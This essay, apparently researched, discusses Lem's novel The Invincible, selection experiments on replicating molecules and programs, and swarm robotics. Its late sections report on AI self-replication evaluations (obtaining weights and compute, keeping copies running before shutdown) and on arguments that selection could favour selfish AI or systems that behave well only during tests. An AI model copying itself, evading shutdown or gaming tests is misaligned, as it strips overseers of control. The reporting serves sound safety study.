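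Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, gave the novel only a paragraph but took the ending more seriously. He wrote that the humans discuss retaliation and finally recognise that the planet's inhabitants have a right to live. He also drew on the critic Maciej Szybist's observation that Lem's characters begin to accept an alien world once they have found it beautiful. Rohan does so among the flies, and the visitors to Eden and the hero of *Solaris* have similar experiences. Jarzębski suggested that beauty may be all that people can grasp of a world whose meaning they cannot understand.

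This describes Rohan well, but not the rest of the crew, who leave after failing to win. People can also find something beautiful without granting it a right. They admire volcanoes, for example, but would still plug one that threatened a town if they could.

### Tiny weapons built on purpose

"The Upside-down Evolution" appeared in German in 1983 and in English in 1986. In it, Lem pretends to summarise a military history of the twenty-first century. Missiles have become so accurate that anything large is easy to destroy, and aircraft and tanks cost so much that even rich states can afford only a few. Armies therefore make their weapons smaller and scatter them. Their designers notice that most of a soldier's work takes instinct rather than intelligence, and that an insect manages with a tiny nervous system. They end up with "synsects", or synthetic insects, which fight in swarms. The title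 refers to the reversal of evolution on Earth, which began with simple forms and later produced large, complicated ones.

According to Lauda, small machines won on Regis III because they needed little energy, but in the later story they win because losing one costs little. For example, an army could spend 100 million dollars on one aircraft or on a million flying devices at 100 dollars each. An enemy missile that costs a million dollars destroys a hundred times its own price if it brings down the aircraft, but it would have to destroy 10,000 of the devices to break even.

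Human intentions also make the competition harder to leave. Horpach can take off because the flies won't follow him, but a state that scraps its synsects still faces its rival's. A treaty would be hard to enforce, since inspectors can count missile silos but not artificial gnats. In Lem's imaginary history, a state can even disguise an attack as a natural disaster, so the victim of a drought or an epidemic may not know whether it is at war, or with whom.

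In the novel *Peace on Earth* (1985), Lem's space traveller Ijon Tichy reads chapters of this military history. The great powers have tried to make their arms race harmless by moving it to the Moon, where programs design weapons and test them against one another. A treaty forbids any government to look at the results. The governments have thus chosen to give up a builder's ability to inspect a design and change it, which Horpach lacks.

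Tichy goes to the Moon to find out what has happened there, and comes home with dust on his spacesuit. The dust is made of microscopic machines, which multiply on Earth and wreck its weapons, computers and software but leave living things unharmed. The machines on Regis III, by contrast, wiped out life on land. This difference may arise because the Moon has no life, so the machines there had only one another to fight.

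Kukulak uses these later works to argue that the Lyrans' technology is less foreign to human engineering than it looks. He also points out that a fly has three arms, as a transistor has three terminals, and suggests that Lem imagined the cloud as a transistor computer that assembles itself. Engineers of the time were building large computers out of thousands of identical transistors, which is close to how the cloud works. Without that similarity, the three arms would be weak evidence.

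### A book that leaves its ideas lying about?

By the twenty-first century, readers knew tiny robots from dozens of other books and films. *Stanislaw Lem, The Invincible* (2015), a review on a personal blog, calls the book the weakest Lem novel the reviewer has read. The reviewer finds the prose as monotonous as a refrigerator's hum and the 83 men on board impossible to tell apart. The reviewer grants that the ideas were ahead of their time, but says that Lem uses them only to argue that the universe is complex and incomprehensible, and that later writers did more with them. Sturgeon had praised the novel for belonging to a grand tradition, but this reviewer thinks it fails in the same way that American science fiction of that tradition usually does.

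The complaint about the crew is fair, and the flaw weakens one of the novel's arguments. Hayles thinks the search for the four missing men rests on the belief that every human being is unique, unlike the flies. Lem asks readers to accept this about men he has hardly distinguished from one another. The complaint about the ideas is less fair, because Rohan's final walk depends on what the scientists have learned about the flies. But the reviewer is right that Lem drops some questions early, especially how a fly could build another.

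Critics who discuss the novel alongside Lem's other books find more in it, but disagree about which books it belongs with. Jarzębski's 2006 essay treats evolution as a kind of plot. He argues that science forbids people to tell evolution as a story with a purpose, but that they cannot make sense of it any other way. He connects even Lem's stories of alien contact to evolution, because two civilisations can communicate only if both are at a suitable stage, like two spinning tops whose holes must line up for a moment. In his reading, even a failed meeting makes the humans take stock of their own history.

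Jarzębski lists *The Invincible* among Lem's contact stories, but it is an odd example, because a swarm without a mind would not communicate at any stage. The last part of his argument fits better, since the crew learn something about themselves. He then divides Lem's works by their endings. He groups *The Invincible* with *Eden* and *Return from the Stars*, which reach a definite conclusion, and places *His Master's Voice* (1968) among the books that leave their central mystery unsolved.

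Kukulak instead regards the novel as the true beginning of Lem's late phase and groups it with *His Master's Voice*. He argues that in the late books Lem used a fictional world to illustrate a thesis and only sketched the parts that did not serve it. To show that Lem was already doing this in *The Invincible*, Kukulak checked the novel's astronomy. The sun of Regis III lies sixteen light years from Zeta Lyrae. The only bright neighbour at about that distance, Epsilon Lyrae, is a group of four stars, all hotter than the Sun, but the sun in the novel is cool and red. Lem also treats Delta Lyrae as part of the same region, although Delta is nearly a thousand light years from Earth and Zeta only about 150. Kukulak concludes that Lem deliberately did not bother, since subtracting one catalogue figure from the other would have exposed the mistake.

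The evidence shows that Lem didn't check, but it doesn't show that he had adopted a new method. His letter suggests that he needed the money and was bored with the job, which might also explain the mistakes. Kukulak also finds traces of two incompatible theories of how stars age, one applied to the Lyrans' sun and the other to that of Regis III. This looks more like confusion than a deliberate choice.

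His stronger evidence is the pattern of disasters that gives his article its title, "Four catastrophes and two evolutions".

| | The planet's animals | The machines |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | A supernova kills the great reptiles, and smaller animals survive | The climate cools and the "cities" die, but the flies survive |
| Disaster brought by visitors | The Lyrans' robots wipe out life on land | The humans consider destroying the necrosphere |

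The plot doesn't require the machines' history to match that of the animals so closely. Kukulak connects the pattern with a 1980s essay by Lem, known in English as "The World as Cataclysm", which argues that life on Earth could not have arisen without a series of catastrophes. Lem may already have had this idea when he wrote the novel twenty years earlier, or he may have copied the animals' history because it was the easiest model available.

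Jarzębski and Kukulak can both be right, because Jarzębski sorts the books by how they end and Kukulak by how Lem built their worlds. Kukulak has a better answer to the 2015 complaint. If Lem used the necrosphere to argue that evolution need not lead to minds, then he did put his main idea to use, and the thin characters are partly a result of that choice.

### Was Lem ahead of his time?

In her 2020 foreword, Hayles lists technologies that science fiction predicted, such as satellites and the atomic bomb, and credits *The Invincible* with predicting artificial life. She thinks later research has confirmed Lem's insight that each member of a swarm needs only a few simple rules, and therefore very little intelligence. She cites computer simulations of fish, birds and bees as evidence.

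The simulations support part of the claim by showing that simple rules can produce coordinated movement, but they don't show that simple machines could join up into a brain or defeat a starship. "Predicted" is also too strong for artificial life as a whole, because work in the field began before the novel came out, although the field got its name afterward. Hayles herself dates speculation about self-reproducing artificial systems to the 1940s, and in 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli was already running populations of self-copying numbers on a computer in Princeton.

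She is more persuasive when she points out that "the invincible" in the title could mean either the ship or the swarm. The Polish also allows this reading, because *Niezwyciężony* is a masculine adjective and agrees with *rój* ("swarm"), though not with *chmura* ("cloud"), which is feminine.

Jarzębski had already objected to praising Lem as a prophet. In *Lem's Vision* (2017), an interview with *Academia*, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, he said that Lem's greatness came from drawing conclusions from inventions in one field and applying them to others, not from being a step ahead of scientific discoveries. *The Invincible* fits this description well. Lem took selection from biology, feedback from cybernetics and self-copying machines from von Neumann, and asked what would happen if all three operated on the same planet for millions of years. Readers can judge his reasoning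 even if no one ever builds such machines.

Swirski sides more with Hayles. His 2023 article *Not Welcome Here* presents Lem as an evolutionary philosopher who was decades ahead in recognising postbiological evolution, meaning evolution that continues in technology after biology. Samuel Butler had described machines as the next stage of evolution in 1863, so the general idea was not new. Lem was more original in denying that the next stage had to be more intelligent. Regis III is also an unusual case of "after biology", because the Lyrans' equipment kept running after they died. The Lyrans had not developed into machines or handed anything over to them.

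Swirski's choice of *Fiasco* (1987) as the companion book is useful because it reverses the ending of *The Invincible*. Its crew reach a planet whose inhabitants want to be left alone, and they try to force contact, with disastrous results. In the *Academia* interview, Jarzębski explains that they can't simply go home because the expedition has cost a fortune and its backers are paying for success. Horpach has already lost men and his best machine, but nobody on Regis III demands that he return with a success.

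### The 2023 video game

Attempts to adapt the novel have had mixed results. Michael Redstone bought the film rights in the late 1960s but could not find producers, and Lem later said the film "would probably have been awful, but I did earn a lot". A Swedish educational computer game, *Rymdresa*, drew on the book in 1991. Rafał Mikołajczyk published a comic-book version in 2019, which reviewers found faithful.

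The Polish studio Starward Industries released a video game, also called *The Invincible*, on 6 November 2023. The player plays as Yasna, a biologist from a small research ship, who reaches Regis III before the Invincible does. She searches for her missing crewmates, mostly on foot, while her commander, Novik, talks to her over the radio. Their conversations give both more personality than most of Lem's crew have.

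The game has several endings, which depend on the player's decisions. The most important decision is whether Yasna leaves the planet or stays. A reader of the novel has no say in whether the ship leaves, but a player who leaves knows that Yasna could have stayed. Yasna does not command a battleship, however, so she cannot give up a war against the flies as Horpach does. The designers kept Rohan's problem of what one person should do among the machines, but largely dropped the problem of what an armed expedition should do when its weapons fail.

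### Priority and influence

Wilkins writes in *Scientists Working on “Smart Dust” That Can Spy on a Room* that a Polish author first theorised smart dust in 1963. Smart dust is a network of tiny sensors that communicate by radio or light. But Lem was not the first to imagine tiny machines. In Boris Zhitkov's story "Microhands" (1931), a man builds microscopic manipulators and uses them for eye surgery. In Lem's own *Eden*, the inhabitants use micromechanical "seeds" to grow a wall around the visitors' ship.

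Earlier writers had imagined things that resemble the cloud. The Martians in Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) are clouds of minute living units that can act together as one mind, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957) is about an intelligent cloud in space. Lem knew both books and, as Kukulak notes, mentions them in *Summa*. Philip K. Dick came closest to the flies themselves in "Autofac" (1955), which ends with an automatic factory scattering metal seeds full of machines smaller than ants. These machines start building new factories.

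As far as anyone can tell, Lem's swarm has neither thoughts nor a plan, which sets it apart from those in the earlier stories. Stapledon's and Hoyle's clouds think, and Dick's tiny machines carry out a factory's plan.

Claims that the novel influenced engineers have little evidence behind them. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, states that Lem, Neal Stephenson and Vernor Vinge strongly influenced the American work on smart dust, and names *The Invincible* and *Peace on Earth*. Maize's *What is smart dust?* says nearly the same thing in similar words. Neither quotes an engineer who worked on the project. The LittleSis entry contains stray footnote numbers, which suggests that someone copied it from elsewhere, so the two sources are probably not independent.

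*The Invincible* may have influenced the idea of smart dust, which came out of a 1992 workshop at RAND and later military studies. In 1997 the Berkeley engineer Kristofer Pister and two colleagues proposed a smart dust project to the American defence research agency DARPA. *The Invincible* had been available in English since 1973, while *Peace on Earth* appeared in English only in 1994, too late for the workshop. But engineers had practical reasons to make sensors small, and their devices were meant to measure and report, not to multiply or fight. The popular accounts include no statement from Pister or his colleagues that would settle the question.

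There are also few documented statements by AI researchers or novelists about the novel's influence on their work. Bruce Sterling and Peter Watts have written novels and stories about capable beings without consciousness, but a shared theme does not prove that they took it from Lem. Nor is there proof of influence in Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny robots escapes human control. Crichton's swarm becomes dangerous by growing intelligent, so even if he had read *The Invincible*, he used the older idea that Lem had rejected.

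## What selection has done to real self-copying molecules and programs

For Lauda's hypothesis to be true, selection must have made the machines of Regis III smaller and simpler, worked without intelligence, and acted on robots that nobody had built to compete. Lem could argue only from fossils and living nature. Three years after the book came out, biologists observed selection acting on bare molecules in a test tube, and programmers later observed it in self-copying programs.

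### RNA in a test tube

Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues at the University of Illinois published the test-tube experiment in 1967, using the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA, and the chain in Qβ is about 4,200 units long. It carries the genes for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. The virus needs these genes to spread from one bacterium to another. Spiegelman's group put the RNA in a tube with ready-made enzyme and plenty of loose units, so a chain could multiply without using the genes.

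After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, which held enzyme and units but no RNA, and let the copying start again. They did this 74 times, gradually cutting the time in each tube to five minutes. Chains that the enzyme finished sooner left more copies in the tube, and therefore more in the next sample. The RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria within the first few transfers, and by the end the chains had lost 83 per cent of their original length. The final length of 218 units often given in popular accounts seems to belong to a different chain, which the same group sequenced in 1973.

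If the enzyme works at a steady speed, a chain with 17 per cent of the length takes 17 per cent of the time to copy. In the test tube, the coat genes only made copying take longer. So selection can favour smaller and simpler replicators, but this was an easy case because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the raw materials. The shortened chains could not have copied themselves without them. The flies have to get their own energy and metal, unless the bushes help supply them.

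Ryo Mizuuchi, Taro Furubayashi and Norikazu Ichihashi took away some of that help in a 2022 experiment. Their RNA had to carry the gene for the copying enzyme, and droplets of water in oil kept each chain close to the enzyme that came from it. Over 120 rounds, one RNA gave rise to a mixture of five kinds. Some kept the gene, while others lost it and used their neighbours' enzyme. The chains without the gene could not take over completely, because a droplet with only such chains makes no enzyme and copies nothing.

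### Parasites in Tierra

The same split had already appeared in a computer. In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described his system Tierra. He set aside memory for 60,000 instructions and put in one self-copying program he had written, an "ancestor" 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, claimed a free stretch of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy, which then ran independently. Ray made the computer introduce occasional errors. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, roughly in order of age, oldest first. Ray gave the programs no task. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes them as evolving while they competed for processor time and memory.

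Before long a program of 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the loop that does the copying, so it could not reproduce alone. But a program in Tierra finds code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and it can run code that belongs to a neighbour. The short program used its neighbours' copying loops. It had little more than half as much code to copy as they did, and it multiplied until it had crowded out the programs it depended on. Then it became rarer too. Some of the longer programs evolved resistance to these parasites. Others evolved to divert the parasites' processor time into copying their own code.

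Ray's runs also produced self-sufficient programs of only 22 instructions, which could copy themselves in less than a fifth of the ancestor's processor time. These programs resemble the flies more closely than the parasite does if flies build other flies, but less closely if the bushes build them.

Even in Tierra, being small was an advantage only under certain rules. Short programs reproduced faster when Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time, but he could cancel that advantage by allotting time in proportion to length. Selection also sometimes made the code more intricate, because that saved time. In some descendants, the copying loop moved three instructions on each pass instead of one, a technique called loop unrolling.

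### Rewards for complexity in Avida

In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida, a system similar to Tierra, to show how selection could build something complicated. A program in Avida gets extra running time for carrying out computations (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024).

The ancestor in this experiment had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Lenski's group rewarded programs for performing any of nine logical operations on numbers by making them run faster. The simplest operation doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. A program could perform it only by combining at least five uses of a more basic operation. The group also gave longer programs proportionally more basic running time, so they weren't automatically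 penalized for extra code.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, each with 3,600 programs. It never evolved in another 50 populations where the group rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations. The group traced one line of descent from the ancestor to the first program that could perform EQU, and counted 111 steps. Of these, 45 were improvements, 48 made no difference and 18 did harm at the time.

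A large reward for the finished ability was therefore useless unless the stages leading to it were also rewarded. The same would apply to intelligence on Regis III. A clever machine might do very well there, but its less clever ancestors would also have had to benefit from each improvement. However, the researchers chose the rewards in Avida, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a series of rewarded steps occurs in nature.

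### When an extra part pays for itself

A simple model shows how the same process could shorten RNA and complicate programs. Suppose a replicator of length L takes in energy, or processor time, at a rate E, and that copying costs an amount proportional to length. Its rate of copying is then proportional to E / L. A variant has an extra part of length x, which multiplies its income by m. It leaves more copies than the original only if

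m × E / (L + x) > E / L

which simplifies to

m > 1 + x / L

A program of 80 instructions that acquires 20 more must raise its income by more than 25 per cent to copy itself faster. The clever machine of Regis III needed the same increase when it used a fifth of its sunlight for thinking. In Spiegelman's tube, extra genes brought no extra income, so m was 1 and any unnecessary length was a disadvantage. Avida already gave longer programs more processor time, so an operation was an advantage if it raised m above 1, and the simplest operation raised it to 2.

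The model leaves out death, parasites and all other interactions between neighbours, but it explains why selection does not favour simplicity or complexity in general. Which one is an advantage depends on the environment.

These replicators had no intelligence to begin with, so they show that selection can work without it, but not that selection can favour less of it. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues tested that more directly in 2013 by breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the two groups' brains differed in size by about 9 per cent. The large-brained females did better in a test with numbers, but large-brained fish had smaller guts, and their first broods had 19 per cent fewer young. In a safe tank with regular meals, the small-brained fish would probably have taken over. When the group later put both kinds into artificial streams with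 a predator, the large-brained females survived better, although the males did not. Selection favours intelligence in guppies, like extra instructions in Avida, only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Spiegelman took his RNA from a virus, and people wrote the self-copying ancestor programs in Tierra and Avida. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without any replicator.

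The researchers filled 131,072 strings with 64 random bytes each. Each string was also a program in a tiny language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program for a limited number of steps, and separated the halves again. A program in this language can overwrite its own bytes, so either half might change. The researchers did not give the programs a goal or score them.

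Usually, little happened for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Then, in some runs, a string appeared that wrote a copy of itself over its partner, and its descendants filled the whole population. This happened within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. One of these replicators is a short loop that copies one byte on each pass while its reading position moves right and its writing position moves left. The copy comes out backwards, but it works just as well because the code is a palindrome.

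The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another. Luck in the starting material could not explain the takeovers, because when the researchers stopped the runs after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 out of 1,000. When they planted one working replicator at the start, it took over in 22 per cent of short runs, so most early replicators probably perish. Takeovers were also about as common without random mutation.

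A follow-up by some of the same researchers has weakened that conclusion. In 2024 the team could recognise replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests single strings. It runs a string with random partners for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the bytes keep coming back. The first replicator appeared after about 5 million tested strings when programs interacted, and after 29 million when strings were drawn completely at random. But when the researchers drew instructions half of the time, instead of 10 times in 256, they needed only 450,000 strings, and adding one more useful byte value to the favoured group reduced that to 94,000. They call this last result a 25-fold improvement on interaction, but that figure seems to compare strings with pairs, and by their own count of strings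 the improvement is about 53-fold.

Chance can thus find replicators faster than interaction can if someone first adjusts the mixture of bytes. Otherwise it is slower. But chance cannot spread the replicators, because a string that only mutates and never meets another string has nowhere to put a copy. Knierim and colleagues also restricted how far newly copied code could build on code copied earlier, and replicators still appeared but did not take over.

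The idea of replicators without a designer is older than either paper. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel with Barricelli's self-copying numbers of the 1950s, which also arose from local rules. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* reports that John Koza found self-copying programs by random search.

After the takeover, replicators began to compete, although nobody had designed them to. In a version that imitated the Z80 microprocessor, the early winners copied themselves two bytes at a time through a temporary storage area. Several variants coexisted at first, but replicators that used the chip's instruction for copying whole blocks of memory usually displaced them.

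No replicator arose by itself in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, or in a variant that the 2024 team designed, even after billions of runs. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, while 25 bytes were enough in the variant. A replicator planted in either language spread quickly.

The reason may be that a 25-byte replicator is too unlikely to arise by chance. In the 2026 work, about one random string in 29 million contained a replicator, which is not much rarer than getting three particular bytes right. The chance of getting 25 particular bytes right is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. There may be many ways to write a replicator of that length, which would improve the odds for the SUBLEQ variant, but they could still be hopeless.

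A metal machine that extracts iron and assembles moving parts must be far more complicated than 25 bytes of code, and a desert would not produce one by chance even in millions of years. Lauda's hypothesis therefore requires the Lyran ship to have provided the first replicators. After that, no further designer is necessary, and nobody has to intend the robots to compete. The experiments support both points.

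### The argument over selfish AI

AI systems multiply because companies train, copy, sell and imitate them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that this is enough for natural selection to shape them, and that the result will be bad for people.

His argument begins with the three conditions for selection. AI systems differ from one another. New ones resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and training data, and he also counts imitation by a rival company as inheritance. Some systems spread more widely than others. He thinks competition is likely to reward companies that let AI systems make decisions without constant checking, because this saves time and wages, and their rivals have to follow. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, while another tells its system not to get caught. The second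 system has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. A few careful developers cannot prevent this, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

Hendrycks calls the likely winners selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. His example from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both. The flies of Regis III are also selfish in this sense, since they displaced the land animals.

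The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, and many breeds are gentle because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows that selection applies in a broad sense, which includes breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. In their view, whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. They point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

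Their logic is sound, but how reassuring it is depends on the breeders. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could do the same with AI. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters". If developers cannot tell a system that behaves well from one that behaves well only during tests, they will multiply both.

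Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so the argument from deception is close to circular. This is a good answer to the claim that breeding must create schemers out of nothing, but a fault that happens to improve test scores can still spread without any scheming, because the developers will unknowingly select for it. Similarly, dog breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

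Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. Boudry replied in Quillette, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that this is further away than they suggest. The disagreement is mainly about timing, since Boudry and Friederich had already accepted in their 2024 paper that superintelligent systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

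Regis III is an ecosystem scenario that began with domesticated machines, which went feral when the Lyrans died. If the early robots redesigned their own offspring, Boudry and Friederich would not call that stage blind selection either, because the robots would have chosen with foresight.

AI development today is much closer to breeding. Customers pay for capable systems, so developers have a financial reason to make them more intelligent. On Regis III, the machines ran on sunlight, which was equally available to clever and stupid ones. Hendrycks expects the winners to be cunning, while in Lem's novel they are simple, and both could be right about the environments they describe.

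### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI system cannot go feral unless it can reproduce without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests parts of this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), obtaining computers to run it on, installing a copy there, and keeping the copy running. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

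The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. The tests are simpler than the real actions, and the institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

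Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had reported higher rates in December 2024. They instructed two freely downloadable models to copy themselves, and one succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. This tested the easier part of self-copying, because the models already had access to their own files and a computer to copy them to, and did not have to steal anything, pay for anything or stay hidden.

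A system with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. To keep the number of copies steady, each copy would then have to make nearly eight attempts, on average, before somebody shut it down. The real chances differ between stages and depend on who is watching, but a population of runaway copies would have to pass a threshold of this kind.

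Even a population that passed it would not necessarily evolve. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. The copies were identical, so none was better than the others at getting past a defence, and a software patch that stopped one stopped them all. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases of selection because they multiply without any source of variation. Exact copies of an AI model also lack variation. Random damage would add little useful variation, because a changed digit in one of billions of weights usually makes no difference.

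Variation could also enter if a copy retrained itself, or collected notes on what had worked and passed them on to its own copies. In a release about the *Evolvable AI* paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary points out that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. This kind of inheritance, which Lysenko wrongly claimed for crops, would be ordinary in software. Evolution could then go much faster than it did in Tierra, and the systems would choose some of the changes themselves.

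Runaway systems might or might not become more intelligent. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while a language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs expensive processors. If only the speed of copying counted, selection would favour smaller and probably less capable systems, as it favoured shorter RNA in Spiegelman's tubes. It would favour more intelligent systems only if their intelligence let them spread to enough additional computers to outweigh the disadvantage of their size.

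To prevent any of this, the release from the Hungarian centre recommends that the reproduction of AI systems remain under centralised human control, which must be "absolute and complete". The Lyrans may have had such control over their robots, but if it depended on people giving permission, it would have ended when the crew died. A safer robot would have needed a part that only its builders could supply. Biologists have tried this with bacteria. In 2015 teams at Harvard and Yale altered *E. coli* so that it could not grow without an amino acid that does not occur in nature. When they tested many billions of cells from their best strains, they found none that could grow without it.

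## What swarms of simple machines can do so far

None of today's small robots can make its own parts, so engineers need no special safeguard to stop them from multiplying. In other respects, Lem's flies are less far-fetched than they were in 1964. Engineers have built light-powered robots smaller than a grain of salt, and groups of a thousand robots that work without a leader, but they have not yet combined the two in the same machines.

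### Three rules for a flock

A cloud on Regis III moves as one body without a commander. Flocks of birds do the same, and a computer animator worked out how little each bird would have to do. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without drawing every bird's path by hand. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in order of priority:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
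2. Velocity matching: fly in the same direction and at the same speed as the neighbours.
3. Flock centring: steer towards the middle of the neighbours.

Each rule yields an acceleration. Because a boid's acceleration is limited, the program goes through the rules in order, adding their accelerations until it reaches the limit. It then trims the last one to fit.

Suppose a boid is at (0, 0), with coordinates giving its position in body lengths east and north. It flies due east at 4 lengths per second and can accelerate by at most 10 lengths per second each second. The figures are invented, and the formulas are simpler than Reynolds's.

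| Neighbour | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (4, 0) |
| B | (6, 3) | (4, 4) |
| C | (3, 8) | (4, 5) |
| Average | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |

Neighbour A is only one length away to the north, so collision avoidance calls for a strong push south, say (0, −6). That uses 6 of the 10 units. The neighbours' average velocity differs from the boid's own by (0, 3), so velocity matching calls for (0, 3) and uses 3 more. Flock centring calls for (3, 4), which has a size of 5, but only 1 unit is left. The program therefore cuts it to a fifth, (0.6, 0.8). The total is

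(0, −6) + (0, 3) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, −2.2)

After a tenth of a second, the boid's velocity has changed from (4, 0) to (4.06, −0.22), and it has begun to move away from A. If the program had added all three accelerations in full, the total would have been (3, 1), and the boid would have turned towards A. Reynolds had this kind of trouble when he averaged the rules, because opposite accelerations cancelled out and a boid could fly straight into a wall.

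The program runs the same calculation for every boid, based on that boid's neighbours, and then repeats the step. Boids placed at random near one another soon form a flock, which can split to pass an obstacle. In an earlier version, Reynolds made every boid steer towards the centre of the whole flock, and a scattered flock rushed inwards all at once. The motion looked natural only when each boid reacted to what was nearby. This approach suits very small machines, because a unit that reacts only to its neighbours needs no more computing power in a swarm of a million than in a swarm of a hundred.

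Reynolds admitted that it was hard to measure how realistic his flocks were. They matched some statistics from real flocks, and people who watched them recognised them at once as flocks. This shows that simple rules can produce flocking, but not that birds use the same rules.

### How many neighbours a starling follows

Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues photographed starlings above Rome's main railway station in the winter of 2005–06 for *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007, published in a journal in 2008). Several cameras took ten pictures a second, and the team used the pictures to work out the position in space of every bird in flocks of up to 2,600.

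The team used the birds' spacing to infer which neighbours a starling reacts to. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly in front of it or behind it, whereas distant birds are equally likely to be in any direction. The team repeated the measurement for the second-nearest neighbour, the third, and so on, and found that the pattern disappeared, on average, after six or seven birds.

The number was about the same in crowded flocks, where the nearest neighbour was 0.7 metres away on average, and in sparse ones, where it was 1.5 metres away. Starlings therefore seem to follow a fixed number of neighbours rather than every bird within a fixed distance. This may help them survive. When the team simulated a predator's attack, flocks that used a fixed distance most often broke into five pieces, while those that used a fixed number most often stayed whole.

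Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They fitted the simplest statistical model that reproduced how closely neighbouring starlings agree in direction, and it implied that each bird interacts with about 21 neighbours. But when they tried the method on simulated flocks, it gave nearly three times the true number, probably because flying birds keep changing neighbours. Correcting for this gave 7.8. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the two results are not fully independent.

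Hayles writes that each animal in a swarm responds only to the "four or five" closest to it. The correct figure for starlings is six or seven, and no single figure fits every species. Ballerini and colleagues cite experiments on shoaling fish that suggest a limit of three to five. *Identifying influential neighbors in animal flocking* reports that fish of one species followed only one or two others at a time during a group U-turn, and at some moments none. These numbers are all small, so Hayles's general point that each animal responds to only a few neighbors still holds.

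Machines can coordinate their movement by each following a few neighbours, but to work together as a brain, as the flies supposedly do, they also have to exchange information.

### A thousand robots on a table

Robots that can exchange messages may still be unable to direct one another to a place. *Swarmrobot.org* (Kernbach, 2011) describes Jasmine, a robot about the size of a large die, 26 millimetres on a side. It could exchange messages with others up to about 30 centimetres away and ran for an hour or two on its battery. In one example, a robot finds something useful and signals the others to come. The message may reach the whole swarm and still be useless, because no robot, including the sender, can determine its own location.

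In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard solved this problem with 1,024 cheap robots called Kilobots. A Kilobot is about three centimetres across and shuffles on stiff legs by vibrating. It sends messages to neighbours within ten centimetres by bouncing infrared light off the table. The strength of the signal lets it estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

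The researchers gave every robot the same program and a picture of the shape the group should form. They packed the robots together and put four specially programmed ones beside them to mark the starting point. Robots on the outside of the crowd crept around its edge until they reached these markers. Once a robot could measure its distance from three others with known positions, it could calculate its own position, as a phone does from satellites. It followed the edge of the growing shape until it was inside the outline, and stopped when it reached the right layer. Later arrivals could then use it to calculate their own positions.

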